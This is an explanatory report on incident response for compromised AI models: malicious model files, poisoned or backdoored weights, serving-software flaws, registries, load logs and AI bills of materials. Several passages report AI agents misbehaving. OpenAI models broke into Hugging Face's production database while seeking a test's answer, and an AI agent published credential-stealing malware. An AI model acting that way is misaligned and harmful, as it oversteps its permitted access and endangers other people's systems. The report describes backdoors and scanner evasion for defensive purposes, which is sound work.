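# Finding and fixing compromised AI models: which environments run a bad version, and how fast it can be replaced

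## What is a compromised AI model, and where does it run?

An AI model like those behind chatbots and coding assistants is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Security specialists would mostly call a model "compromised" only if someone had tampered with it. The people who have to respond need a broader definition that also covers models that behave unsafely without tampering and models that attackers can reach through the software around them, because in each case somebody has to find out where the model runs, stop it there, and replace it with something sound.

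### From a file to a running service

A model artifact is the file or folder of files that makes up one exact model on disk. The weights take up nearly all of the space. The artifact also contains configuration files and usually a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text the model reads. Some artifacts also include Python code, for models whose design the standard libraries do not support.

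An artifact does nothing until serving software, such as the open-source programs vLLM and llama.cpp, loads the weights into memory and opens an endpoint, a network address where the running model answers requests. Databricks, a data-platform company, recommends that its customers first put each new artifact in a registry of model versions and use a movable label to mark the version in use. When an engineer points a live endpoint at a new version, Databricks' serving product keeps the old one running until the new one is ready. This is convenient in an ordinary upgrade, but it means a compromised version can keep doing harm until its replacement is ready.

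### Four kinds of trouble

What responders have to replace depends on which part of the model is compromised. The case most like ordinary malware is harmful code hidden in a model's files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. Two of the five contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's machine remotely. The attacker had added it after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software never reads, so the model ran as usual. Days later the attacker rewrote the chat template so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to copy. Running that command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Responders have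 to replace the file in this case, but they can keep the weights, because Düzgün's repair tool builds a clean file around them. If the code has already run, responders must also change every password and key the machine held.

That attack still needed a person to run a command, but with some file formats, loading the model is enough. Pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects, stores a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Legitimate files need this because rebuilding a complicated object can require a function call. But the format itself doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so a file can call the one that passes commands to the operating system, and loading the model then runs whatever the attacker wrote. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes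 a harmless demonstration in which loading a doctored file prints a taunt and then returns the original data intact. A model that loads and answers correctly may therefore have run an attacker's code while loading.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, removes the mechanism that lets a model file run code when it is loaded. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that a file in this format consists of a short header describing the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies these values into memory and has no instructions to carry out. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. The loader also rejects a file unless the numbers declared in its header fill the rest of it exactly, which rules out the appended program that Düzgün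 found.

Pickle is still widely used. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, has by default limited pickle files to a short list of approved functions. That helps, but 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories in the study contained a model the restricted loader could not open, and some libraries switch the restriction off to keep their own models working. Users who load models without the restriction rely on scanners that look for suspicious imports. Hugging Face describes its scanner as "not 100% foolproof", and Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

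A numbers-only format like safetensors does not protect the whole folder either. An attacker can still alter the chat template, which is in a text file beside the weights, and any Python code in the folder can still run if the user allows it.

No file format protects against harm in the weights themselves. An attacker may edit the weights directly or poison the data that a developer trains on. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of fake reviews planted in a dataset so that the model favours certain products. Some tampering creates a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions, such as when a secret phrase makes a model classify harmful content as safe. In all these cases, the weights have to be replaced with an earlier clean version or retrained ones. If the fault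 came from the data, the data needs cleaning before retraining, or the new model will have the same fault. A backdoor can also survive further training meant to remove it.

A model can also do harm exactly as its developer built it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI disclosed such a case in July 2026. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face's production database while looking for the answer to a problem in an internal test. Nobody had tampered with them. Jailbreaks, in which a user prompts an intact model in a way that gets past its safeguards, are another example. These cases are harder to fix by replacing the model, because there may be no clean copy to return to and an earlier version may share the weakness. The developer can train new weights. Until they are ready, it can change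 what surrounds the model, for instance by adding a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests or answers) or removing the model's access to other systems.

In the last case, the model is sound but the software serving it has a flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes one such flaw in vLLM. When a client sends an invalid image, the server returns an error message that leaks a memory address. The leak cuts the number of guesses an attacker needs to find where the program sits in memory from four billion to about eight. By combining the leak with a second bug, the attacker can run code on the server. Installing version 0.14.1 or later fixes the flaw without any change to the weights. Later flaws can require further updates. By June 2026, anyone running vLLM in one particular mode had to move to 0.22.0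 because of another flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026).

Real incidents can fall under more than one heading. Debian's *CVE-2026-22807* records that some versions of vLLM ran Python code stored with the model weights at server startup, even if the operator had not allowed it. The bug was in the software, but an attacker needed a malicious model folder to exploit it. An organisation that updated vLLM but kept the folder would still have a harmful artifact, whose code could run in another program that trusts it.

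### Development, staging and production

Organisations rarely keep a model in one place. They build it in one environment, test it in a second and put it to real use in a third, and the same artifact may sit in all of them. Databricks' recommended arrangement is fairly typical:

| Environment | Data | Users | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Experimental tables, plus production data to read, or a snapshot of it | Data scientists | Loose; data scientists read and write freely |
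| Staging | Temporary test data, sometimes a small subset | Engineers and automated tests | Set to resemble production as closely as is reasonable |
| Production | Full, current data and real requests | Engineers who run it; customers and applications that depend on it | Tight; data scientists can usually look but not change |

Databricks' *Model deployment patterns* describes two ways to move a model between these environments. An organisation can move the model file itself, so that production runs the same file that development made, or it can move the training code and retrain the model in each environment on that environment's data. Databricks prefers moving the code in most situations and suggests moving the file where training is very expensive or hard to repeat. Large language models are among the most expensive models to train, so organisations mostly move the file. If that file is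 compromised, the same bad model is in every environment. If the organisation moved the code instead, the three copies have different weights, and poisoned production data may have spoiled only one of them.

A bad model can do harm in development, before any customer uses it. Malicious code in its files can run as soon as an engineer loads it, and that engineer's machine tends to hold keys to other systems. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an example from research by the security firm JFrog. On 24 November 2026 an AI agent published a fake model whose Python files stole credentials before any weights loaded. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had made it and posted that machine's secrets, including a database password, publicly on Hugging Face. JFrog found no other victim. But a data scientist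 who had tried the model would have run the same code, quite possibly on a machine with read access to production data.

Development copies also move to other environments. A version that looks promising in an experiment goes on to staging and then to customers, and if nobody has recorded where it came from, the fault goes with it. In the other direction, Databricks advises letting data scientists load production models into development for comparison, so a team that withdraws a bad model from production may leave a working copy in somebody's notebook. A model under test can also reach outside its environment, as OpenAI's models did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stresses that such systems are most capable of this when testers have removed the safeguards, which people do in test environments but seldom in production.

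### Hosted and self-run models

What an organization can do about a compromised model depends on whether it holds the weights. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and the customer has only an address, an account and the name of a version. The customer cannot inspect the weights file, compute its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does) or repair the model. It can only stop sending requests or switch to another version. The provider can withdraw the model from all customers at once, whether or not they are ready.

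A self-run model is one whose weights the organisation holds and runs on computers it controls, including rented cloud machines if the organisation chose the file and can delete it. Nobody outside the organisation can withdraw such a model. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories from Düzgün's scan by 29 November 2026, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the files stayed on the machines of everyone who had already downloaded them. The German site also found one of the five, with an identical hash, still available under a different name on Ollama, another service for distributing models, where it had 173 downloads. Many organisations use both kinds of model, sometimes within one application, and need to search for each kind separately.

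### Four stages and the time of exposure

The work of getting rid of a bad model falls into four stages. Notice lasts from the moment the bad version starts running until someone with the authority to act accepts that it is bad. Location lasts until the organisation knows every environment that runs it. Containment lasts until every one of those copies has stopped doing harm, and the lasting fix until something sound is running in their place. If N, L, C and F stand for the lengths of these stages, the total time of exposure is their sum:

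E = N + L + C + F

The sum includes F, even though a model that has been switched off does no harm, because containment is often partial. CoSAI's list of containment measures includes stricter content filters and limits on the rate of requests, both of which leave the flawed model running. It also includes returning to an earlier version, which works only if that version is sound. The stages can overlap, because a sensible team switches off the first copy it finds without waiting for a full list. In that case, each stage is measured from the end of the one before, so that no hour is counted twice.

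In a hypothetical case, a poisoned model runs for 30 days before anyone knows. Finding the copies takes 6 days, switching them off takes an hour, and replacing them takes 14 days. The exposure lasts a little over 50 days, and switching the copies off faster could shorten it by at most one hour.

An alarm alone does not meet the definition of notice. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents in its test environment, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The breach of Hugging Face came to light in July. The alert did not end the first stage, because the people who received it did not conclude that anything had to be stopped.

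Standard guidance tends not to treat finding the copies of a compromised model as a separate stage. CoSAI's response phases are preparation, detection, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterwards. For finding the copies, the framework relies on inventories the organisation should already have. Many organisations do not have them. In a survey of 500 security practitioners by the software company Harness, cited by VentureBeat, 62% had no way to tell where their organisation was using large language models.

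## How can an organisation find every environment that runs a given model?

An organisation can find a bad model quickly only if it has kept a record that links the exact file to every machine that loaded it. To build that record, the organisation hashes the file, registers it as a version, records who approved it, promotes it towards production, and logs each time a machine loads it. Without the load logs, the record would show only what the organisation meant to run.

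### From the file to the load log

The team should hash the artifact as soon as it arrives or training finishes. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 64-character hash that two different files practically never share. A model folder contains several files, so the team hashes each one, lists the hashes beside the file names, and hashes the list to get one fingerprint for the folder. It should also keep the separate hashes. A warning from outside may give only the hash of the weights file, and an attacker who rewrites the chat template changes the folder's hash but not the hash of the weights.

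Registration gives the file a name that people can use. MLflow, an open-source registry, gives each new file added under a model's name the next version number and a link to the training run that produced it. These numbers apply only within the registry, so a security firm's warning will not include them. But a team can store the file's hash as a key-value tag on the version and search for it later.

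Approval can also be recorded as a tag, such as the documentation's example of a validation status that changes from "pending" to "approved". MLflow's *Model registry & deployment* also advertises an audit trail of who approved each change and when. In an incident, asking the approver is often the quickest way to learn what a model does and who depends on it. An approval applies only to the exact file that people tested, so the serving software should compare hashes before loading a file and refuse it if it has changed since the test.

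The load log comes after promotion, which marks a version as the one production should use. Each time serving software loads a model, it should hash the files it read and send a line to a central log with the time, the endpoint, the requested model name, the hash, and any adapters. It should add another line when the model leaves memory. Copying the hash from the registry would be quicker, but the log would then be wrong wherever the file on the machine differs from the registered one. Hashing a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, takes almost five minutes at half a gigabyte a second.

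For a hosted model, the nearest substitute for a hash is the provider's exact version name. The organisation can log this name with every request, along with the application that sent it. If an application asks for a movable label such as "latest", the organisation should log the version named in the provider's reply, if the reply names one.

### Ways of marking the production version

Older versions of MLflow gave each model version a stage. ZenML, a maker of machine-learning pipeline software, lists the stages as None, Staging, Production and Archived, and describes the aliases in MLflow 3 as a more flexible replacement. An alias is a movable label of the kind Databricks recommends. If production software loads the version called "champion", an engineer can change what production uses by moving that alias from version 1 to version 2. One version can have several aliases, which suits a company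 that runs it in several places.

The change from stages to aliases can cause a search to miss models. ZenML's software translates the old Production stage into the alias "champion", so a search for the alias "production" finds nothing.

A more serious problem is that moving an alias affects only programs that load the model afterwards. A server that loaded version 1 last week keeps it in memory until it reloads the model, even though the registry now lists version 2 as the champion. Responders therefore need to know when each server last loaded the model and which version the alias pointed to at that time.

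Databricks includes the environment in a model's three-part name, which starts with a catalog such as "dev" or "prod". Administrators can set different permissions on each catalog, which makes it harder for a data scientist to delete or replace a production model by accident. But the same file can then have an entry in each catalog, possibly with a different version number, so responders have to search every catalog. According to Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, a model in the production catalog doesn't necessarily serve production traffic, and the training examples on the same page register new versions there directly.

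Snowflake, another data-platform company, uses a model's default version to mark which version is in production. Every model must have a default, so users cannot mark a model as having no production version yet. As a workaround, the company suggests registering a first version that only returns an error. A list of default versions will therefore include some models that nobody has put into production.

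All of these methods work well enough for choosing which version to load next. Separate entries per environment are probably the safest for finding a bad version, because a stale label is less likely to hide which environment a version was meant for. But none of the methods lists the servers that have a given version in memory.

### Where to look when the records are incomplete

Few organisations will have a complete load log when the first warning arrives, so they have to piece the answer together from other sources. VentureBeat suggests looking through cloud bills for model services such as Amazon's SageMaker and Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, through network logs for downloads from Hugging Face, and through the settings of running programs for the keys that give access to hosted models. Each source has its own blind spots:

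| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Registered versions, with their owners and any stored hashes | Models nobody registered; which servers loaded a version |
| Deployment configuration | The model each endpoint should load when it next starts | Servers that somebody started by hand; the exact version, if the file names an alias |
| Cloud bills | Teams that pay for model services or rent AI chips | The exact model, in many cases; the organisation's own machines; use since the last bill |
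| Network logs | Downloads from model-sharing sites; traffic to providers of hosted models | Files copied from a colleague or an external drive; anything older than the logs |
| Gateway logs | Requests to models through a central server, with the version name and the application | Applications that contact the provider directly |
| Inspection of running machines | Model files on disk, and which of them a program has open | Machines that are switched off or outside the organisation's control; changes made in memory |

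A sensible first step is to search the registry and the deployment configuration, which takes minutes, and switch off whatever turns up. Inspecting machines takes longer but gives the best evidence, since it shows the file itself. Responders can speed up the inspection by hashing only files with exactly the same number of bytes as the bad one, which avoids reading terabytes of unrelated models.

Bills and network logs are useful for finding teams that nobody knew were using AI. They rarely show which model version a team runs, so the next step is usually to phone the team and ask.

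VentureBeat also suggests that organisations without a registry start with a spreadsheet, with columns for the model's name, owner, data classification, location, source and date of last check. That is much better than nothing, but it lacks the hash and exact version, which an organisation needs to match a warning about a specific file to its own models. Adding them would take little work.

### One bad hash and twelve endpoints

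Consider an invented insurance company with four endpoints in development, three in staging and five in production. On 4 March a security firm warns that a public model contains a backdoor, and gives the hash of its weights file, shortened here to 9f3c. The company's registry contains these versions:

| Model name | Version | Hash of weights | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| claims-reader | 6 | a41e | None |
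| claims-reader | 7 | 9f3c | None; champion until 2 March |
| claims-reader | 8 | 5d02 | champion |
| letter-writer | 1 | 9f3c | champion |
| fraud-notes | 2 | c7b8 | champion |

Two teams had downloaded the same public model and registered it under different names. The company also has a load log:

| Endpoint | Model requested | Hash loaded | Loaded | Unloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dev-1 | claims-reader, version 7 | 9f3c | 10 Feb | |
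| dev-2 | claims-reader, version 8 | 5d02 | 24 Feb | |
| dev-3 | A folder called "test-model" | 9f3c | 19 Feb | |
| dev-4 | fraud-notes, version 2 | c7b8 | 5 Feb | |
| staging-1 | claims-reader, version 8 | 5d02 | 26 Feb | |
| staging-2 | letter-writer, champion | 9f3c | 17 Feb | |
| staging-3 | fraud-notes, version 2 | c7b8 | 9 Feb | |
| prod-1 | claims-reader, champion | 9f3c | 14 Feb | 2 March |
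| prod-1 | claims-reader, champion | 5d02 | 2 March | |
| prod-2 | claims-reader, champion | 9f3c | 14 Feb | |
| prod-3 | letter-writer, champion | 9f3c | 20 Feb | |
| prod-4 | fraud-notes, champion | c7b8 | 12 Feb | |
| prod-5 | claims-reader, version 6 | a41e | 15 Jan | |

An engineer asks the log for every endpoint that loaded the bad hash and has not unloaded it:

```
SELECT endpoint, loaded
FROM load_log
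WHERE hash = '9f3c' AND unloaded IS NULL;
```

The query returns five endpoints: dev-1, dev-3, staging-2, prod-2 and prod-3. Without the final condition it also returns the first entry for prod-1, which ran the bad model for 16 days before an engineer restarted it. That endpoint is sound now, but the company may need to review its output from those 16 days.

If someone had instead recognised the hash as that of claims-reader and searched for the name, they would have found six endpoints, of which only two, dev-1 and prod-2, have the bad version. The company would have switched off four sound endpoints and left three bad ones running, including prod-3, which writes to customers.

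Searching for "claims-reader, version 7" would have done worse, because only dev-1 specifies that version by number. Prod-2 specifies the "champion" alias, which the registry now assigns to version 8, so the search would have missed it. But prod-2 still runs version 7, because it started before the alias moved and nobody has restarted it since.

The query takes seconds, compared with six days for the search in the earlier hypothetical case. But it finds only exact copies. If a data scientist had compressed version 7 to fit on a smaller machine, the compressed model would have a different hash, and the company would need lineage records to link it to version 7. The company could keep these records in an AI bill of materials.

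### Adapters, laptops and unapproved use

An adapter changes a model's behaviour without changing the base weights file, so checking the base model's hash on every endpoint will not reveal a malicious adapter. Some serving software can load adapters while it is running and apply different ones to different requests. An adapter is also a file, so the server can hash it and log it. If the server switches between adapters, its request log should also name the adapter used for each answer. VentureBeat calls it impossible to track which version is running once teams use LoRA adapters, the most common kind, but this is true only of a server that keeps no record of them.

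Laptops are often switched off or away from the office network when the search runs, so responders have to leave the search in place and let each machine report when it reconnects. The last copy may turn up weeks after the first. A model's name on a laptop is also a poor guide to what the file contains, as with the renamed malicious file on Ollama. Ollama's software stores each downloaded file under a name that includes its SHA-256 hash, so on machines that use it, responders can search the file names for the bad version's hash without reading the files.

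Unapproved use is harder to find because staff have not told anyone which tools they use. VentureBeat warns that accounting, finance and consulting teams may have built applications that connect company data to several hosted models, and advises asking every department. It cites IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which unauthorised AI use accounted for one in five reported breaches and added $670,000 to the cost of an incident. Asking works only if staff expect to be offered an approved alternative and not to be punished. Otherwise, some departments will hide their use and the inventory will be incomplete.

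### Weights changed after loading

A hash identifies a file on disk, but the model that answers requests is a copy of that file in memory. An attacker who alters the copy leaves the file and its hash unchanged. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers a report on this risk that the security firm Eclypsium published on 29 October 2026. A running model depends on the operating system, graphics drivers, memory controllers and firmware (low-level software built into a computer's components). Eclypsium argues that an attacker who controls any of these could change how the model behaves, and that the host machine is the easiest target. Its examples are subtle changes that lead a model to write code with weaker security checks or choose an unsafe software package. Users could easily mistake either for an ordinary error.

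Such an attack would get past every step from the hash to the load log, and possibly an inspection of the machine. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) gives the example of the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators control a server remotely. If an attacker takes over that processor or the AI chips' firmware, monitoring software at higher levels may no longer work properly. A tool that runs on the server and checks the weights could then report no problem.

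A team can check from outside by sending a fixed set of prompts to every endpoint that should be running weights with the same hash, with randomness switched off, and comparing the answers. Different hardware can produce slightly different answers from identical weights, so the team has to know what variation is normal. The method would also miss a change that appears only on rare prompts.

Eclypsium sells protection for this layer of the machine, but the attacks it describes are feasible. They would require deep control of a server, and an attacker with that control can usually do something simpler, such as steal data or replace the model file. For most organisations, the lack of a load log is a much bigger problem. The checks make more sense for a few endpoints where a small, lasting bias would do serious damage, such as those that write security software.

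### Inventories in banks and government

Long before large language models existed, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, told US banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. Retired models matter in an incident because a rollback may bring one back, and because the bank may have to review decisions it based on a model it no longer runs.

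Regulators replaced that text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, describes keeping comprehensive information on models "under development or in use" as common industry practice. Its passage on inventories no longer mentions retired models. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated the 2011 version as if it were law, while the new one states that it sets no enforceable standards. Regulators can still act against a bank if its poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

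The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. It therefore covers a conventional model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that discusses them with customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same text to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also announced that regulators would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

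In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. It calls all AI "super intelligence", as the US administration now does. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank's inventory under the framework may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, its origin, and the arrangements for monitoring it and keeping the business running if the system fails. The framework also mentions a complete inventory and approval at important points in a system's life. A bank that did all this would have much of what responders need, but the framework places no new requirements on banks.

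Federal agencies have a firmer duty to keep an inventory, although theirs is less useful for finding a particular model. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires most agencies to report their AI uses every year and give the stage of each one. The stages are "pre-deployment" (development and purchasing), "pilot" (limited trials), "deployed" (regular use) and "retired" (reported the year before and since ended). An agency has to list a use as retired once and can then drop it.

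Each entry in this inventory describes a use of AI, such as sorting benefit claims, and one use may involve several models. The form has fields for the vendor and the system's name, but not for the model's name, version or hash. An official who had the hash of a compromised model could only filter the list by vendor and write to the contact address for each entry. That would still miss many environments, because agencies can report a common commercial use, such as writing code or drafting documents, once for the whole agency. The inventory also excludes the defence department, intelligence agencies and most basic research.

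The totals depend heavily on what agencies choose or are required to count. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were in a pilot or deployed, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 9% were retired. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which a spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, including the addition of research projects. Some agencies also don't keep the permanent identifiers that would let a reader follow an entry from year to year.

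An inventory can also miss a system altogether. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, describes an inspector general's review of the Small Business Administration. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and left out a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot a high-impact use, a category with stricter rules, but the agency's managers did not. The agency agreed to set up a process for collecting every use and to update the list at least once a year. However, a model can go through development, staging and production between two yearly updates.

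### How many organisations can answer

In the Harness survey of security practitioners in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, 62% could not tell where their organisation used language models. Finding a compromised model file by its hash is harder, because someone who can name every department that uses language models may not know which version each one runs. The share of organisations able to trace a specific file is therefore probably well below the remaining 38%.

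The 62% should be treated with caution, though, because Harness sells tools for delivering and securing software, and a large gap in visibility helps to sell them. The respondents also work in security, so some may not have seen records that a machine-learning team keeps. JFrog, which sells a registry for models and other software, found in 2025 that over a third of organisations still relied on manual work to manage access to approved models, according to its technology chief, quoted in VentureBeat. Staff can keep a list by hand for a dozen endpoints, but the list will soon be out of date in an organisation that changes models every week.

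*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a more recent figure, based on a count of machines. In a study published in September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet. Only 2% of them, roughly 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which demands credentials before the server answers a web request. Mysterium VPN sells private network connections, so it too has an interest in the result. Some of the other 98% may check for a password or key in another way, and the count does not show how many endpoints were missing from their owners' records. It does suggest that many people set up models without the controls a security team would normally insist on. An organisation can run the same kind of scan on its own internet addresses without waiting for any department to reply, and then compare the endpoints it finds with its load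 log.

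## What does an AI bill of materials tell responders, and what does it omit?

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI system. Responders can use it to find which of their systems contain a bad model and, if somebody recorded the lineage, which of their other models were derived from it. It does not show where those systems are running, so responders have to join it to a load log or another deployment record to find them.

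### Lists of software components

The AI bill of materials is adapted from the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the outside libraries in a program, the further libraries they rely on, and the version of each. Published vulnerability entries identify the affected component and range of versions, so a scanner can compare them with the list and report any matches. For example, a bill that lists vLLM 0.14.0 would match the image-handling flaw that version 0.14.1 fixed. The owner can search every bill it holds on the day a flaw becomes public, without needing the source code.

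The search works only if the versions in the list are exact. Many tools build the list from a project file, in which a developer states a range of acceptable versions. A lock file instead records the versions actually installed, including those of the libraries that other libraries need. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, a study of 2,414 open-source projects, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) found that lists built from lock files were accurate and consistent. They blame ambiguous input for the disagreements between tools that other researchers had found. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), agreement between tools on which packages a program contained fell as low as 7.84%.

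Accurate lists still produced many useless alerts. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand, 92.0% of the alerts were false, mainly because the program never called the vulnerable code. Tracing which functions each program calls removed 61.9% of these false alerts. This problem should be smaller for poisoned weights, because a server that answers requests with a bad model almost certainly uses those weights.

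### The G7 and CISA lists

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies work with the European Commission, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It groups the information into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the bill, when, and with which tool |
| System level properties | The system's name, version, producer, components, data flows and intended use |
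| Models | The identity, origin, training and licence of each model |
| Datasets properties | The identity, hash, origin and sensitivity of each dataset |
| Infrastructure | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties | Security controls, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

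The models cluster matters most to responders. The producer chooses a readable name for the model, and the bill can list alternative names. The identifier is a key that software can look up in a database, such as a package URL, which combines the place a package came from with its name and version. The version distinguishes one release from the next, and the bill's author should write "unknown" if the producer did not supply one. The hash is computed from the weights or another model file, and a companion element names the method used. An author who cannot access the file should write "unknown", so a bill that a customer writes for a hosted model will normally have no hash.

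This cluster has no separate element for lineage. Suppliers record it in the model's description, along with the model's capabilities and limitations, and can name the model it was fine-tuned from or known models made from it. A supplier could write "based on a popular open model" there, which would be useless to a search program. The metadata cluster has a more structured element that can record that one component derives largely from another. Neither element's definition includes the ancestor's hash.

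The G7 elements are voluntary, although some countries' laws may separately require part of the same information. They are meant to supplement the general minimum elements for software, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies updated on 29 July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a hash for each component and calls for a new bill with every version of a product. It also creates no legal requirements, and although it applies to AI software, it refers readers to the G7 document for elements specific to AI.

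CISA's general list allows a bill to leave out files that contain no code. Safetensors files contain only data, so a supplier could follow the list and still omit a model's weights. A responder could use such a bill to find a vulnerable copy of vLLM but not a poisoned model.

No element in the G7 text records where a system is running now. The closest are the data-flow element, which can list the system's input and output endpoints, and the infrastructure elements, which cover runtime environments and link to the hardware. Uptime, one of the performance indicators, shows at most that some copy has been running. The invented insurance company could not learn from any of these that prod-2 loaded version 7 on 14 February and still has it in memory.

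A supplier could not fill in a field for where the product runs, because a thousand customers may run the product that a single bill describes. The product's contents change with each new release, but its locations change whenever an engineer starts or stops a server, so it makes sense to record the two separately and link the records by hash. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a bill is not sufficient and has to be connected to scanners and security advisories, though it does not mention deployment records.

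### From a warning to a running copy

Most AI bills of materials use the SPDX or CycloneDX format. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, gained sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. CycloneDX also covers machine-learning models, and its version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

Suppose that a data scientist at the insurance company had compressed version 7 of claims-reader to fit on a smaller machine. A short CycloneDX bill for the new model could look like this, with the hashes shortened as before:

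```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "claims-reader-small",
    "version": "1",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e61b" }],
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "claims-reader",
        "version": "7",
        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f3c" }]
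      }]
    }
  }]
}
```

The first two fields identify the format. The "version" field below them gives the bill's version, and the model's version comes further down. The "ancestors" field records the model's lineage. In CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, the sample entry gives the ancestor's name, version and description in that field, with links to two other documents, but no hash. The company's bill includes the ancestor's hash so that responders can search for it.

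The security firm's warning gives the hash 9f3c. A responder searches every bill for it and finds it here, under the ancestor. The compressed model's own hash is e61b, so the next step is to find out which endpoints have loaded that. If the company copies the hashes from its bills into a table called "bill", one query can do both steps:

```
SELECT load_log.endpoint, load_log.loaded
FROM load_log
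JOIN bill ON load_log.hash = bill.model_hash
WHERE bill.ancestor_hash = '9f3c'
  AND load_log.unloaded IS NULL;
```

The query might return a thirteenth endpoint, dev-5, which the earlier search for 9f3c would have missed. The responder then repeats the query with e61b as the ancestor, in case somebody made another model from the compressed one, and continues until there are no new results. The search of the bills would find nothing without the ancestor's hash. If the load log were missing, the responder would know that a suspect model called claims-reader-small exists but would have to search for where it is running. Somebody must also test whether the compressed model has the backdoor.

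*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) tests this kind of join by linking bills to telemetry, the records that programs produce while they run. This changed the verdict on whether a flaw was exploitable in 31% of the AI-specific cases, compared with matching an ordinary software list alone. Flaws that the ordinary list would have flagged for action became "not affected" in some workloads, and stayed "affected" where the system was calling tools and outside services. Judging by current activity is reasonable for a flaw in a library, but responders should be more careful with a poisoned model, because a file that no server is using now may be loaded later.

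Researchers outside an organisation don't have its AI bills of materials or logs. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) instead searched public code on GitHub and applications on Hugging Face for references to vulnerable models, to find out who uses them. This method can find projects that name a model in their code, but it misses private code and cannot show whether anyone is running the projects.

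### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) report the largest measurement so far in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They collected records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a free generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit, on each one. The generator reads what the developer has published about a model, writes a CycloneDX bill, and scores it out of 100 for completeness. The average score was 54.31 and the highest 68.7.

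| Field | Share of bills that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use; ethical considerations; information about training | 0% |

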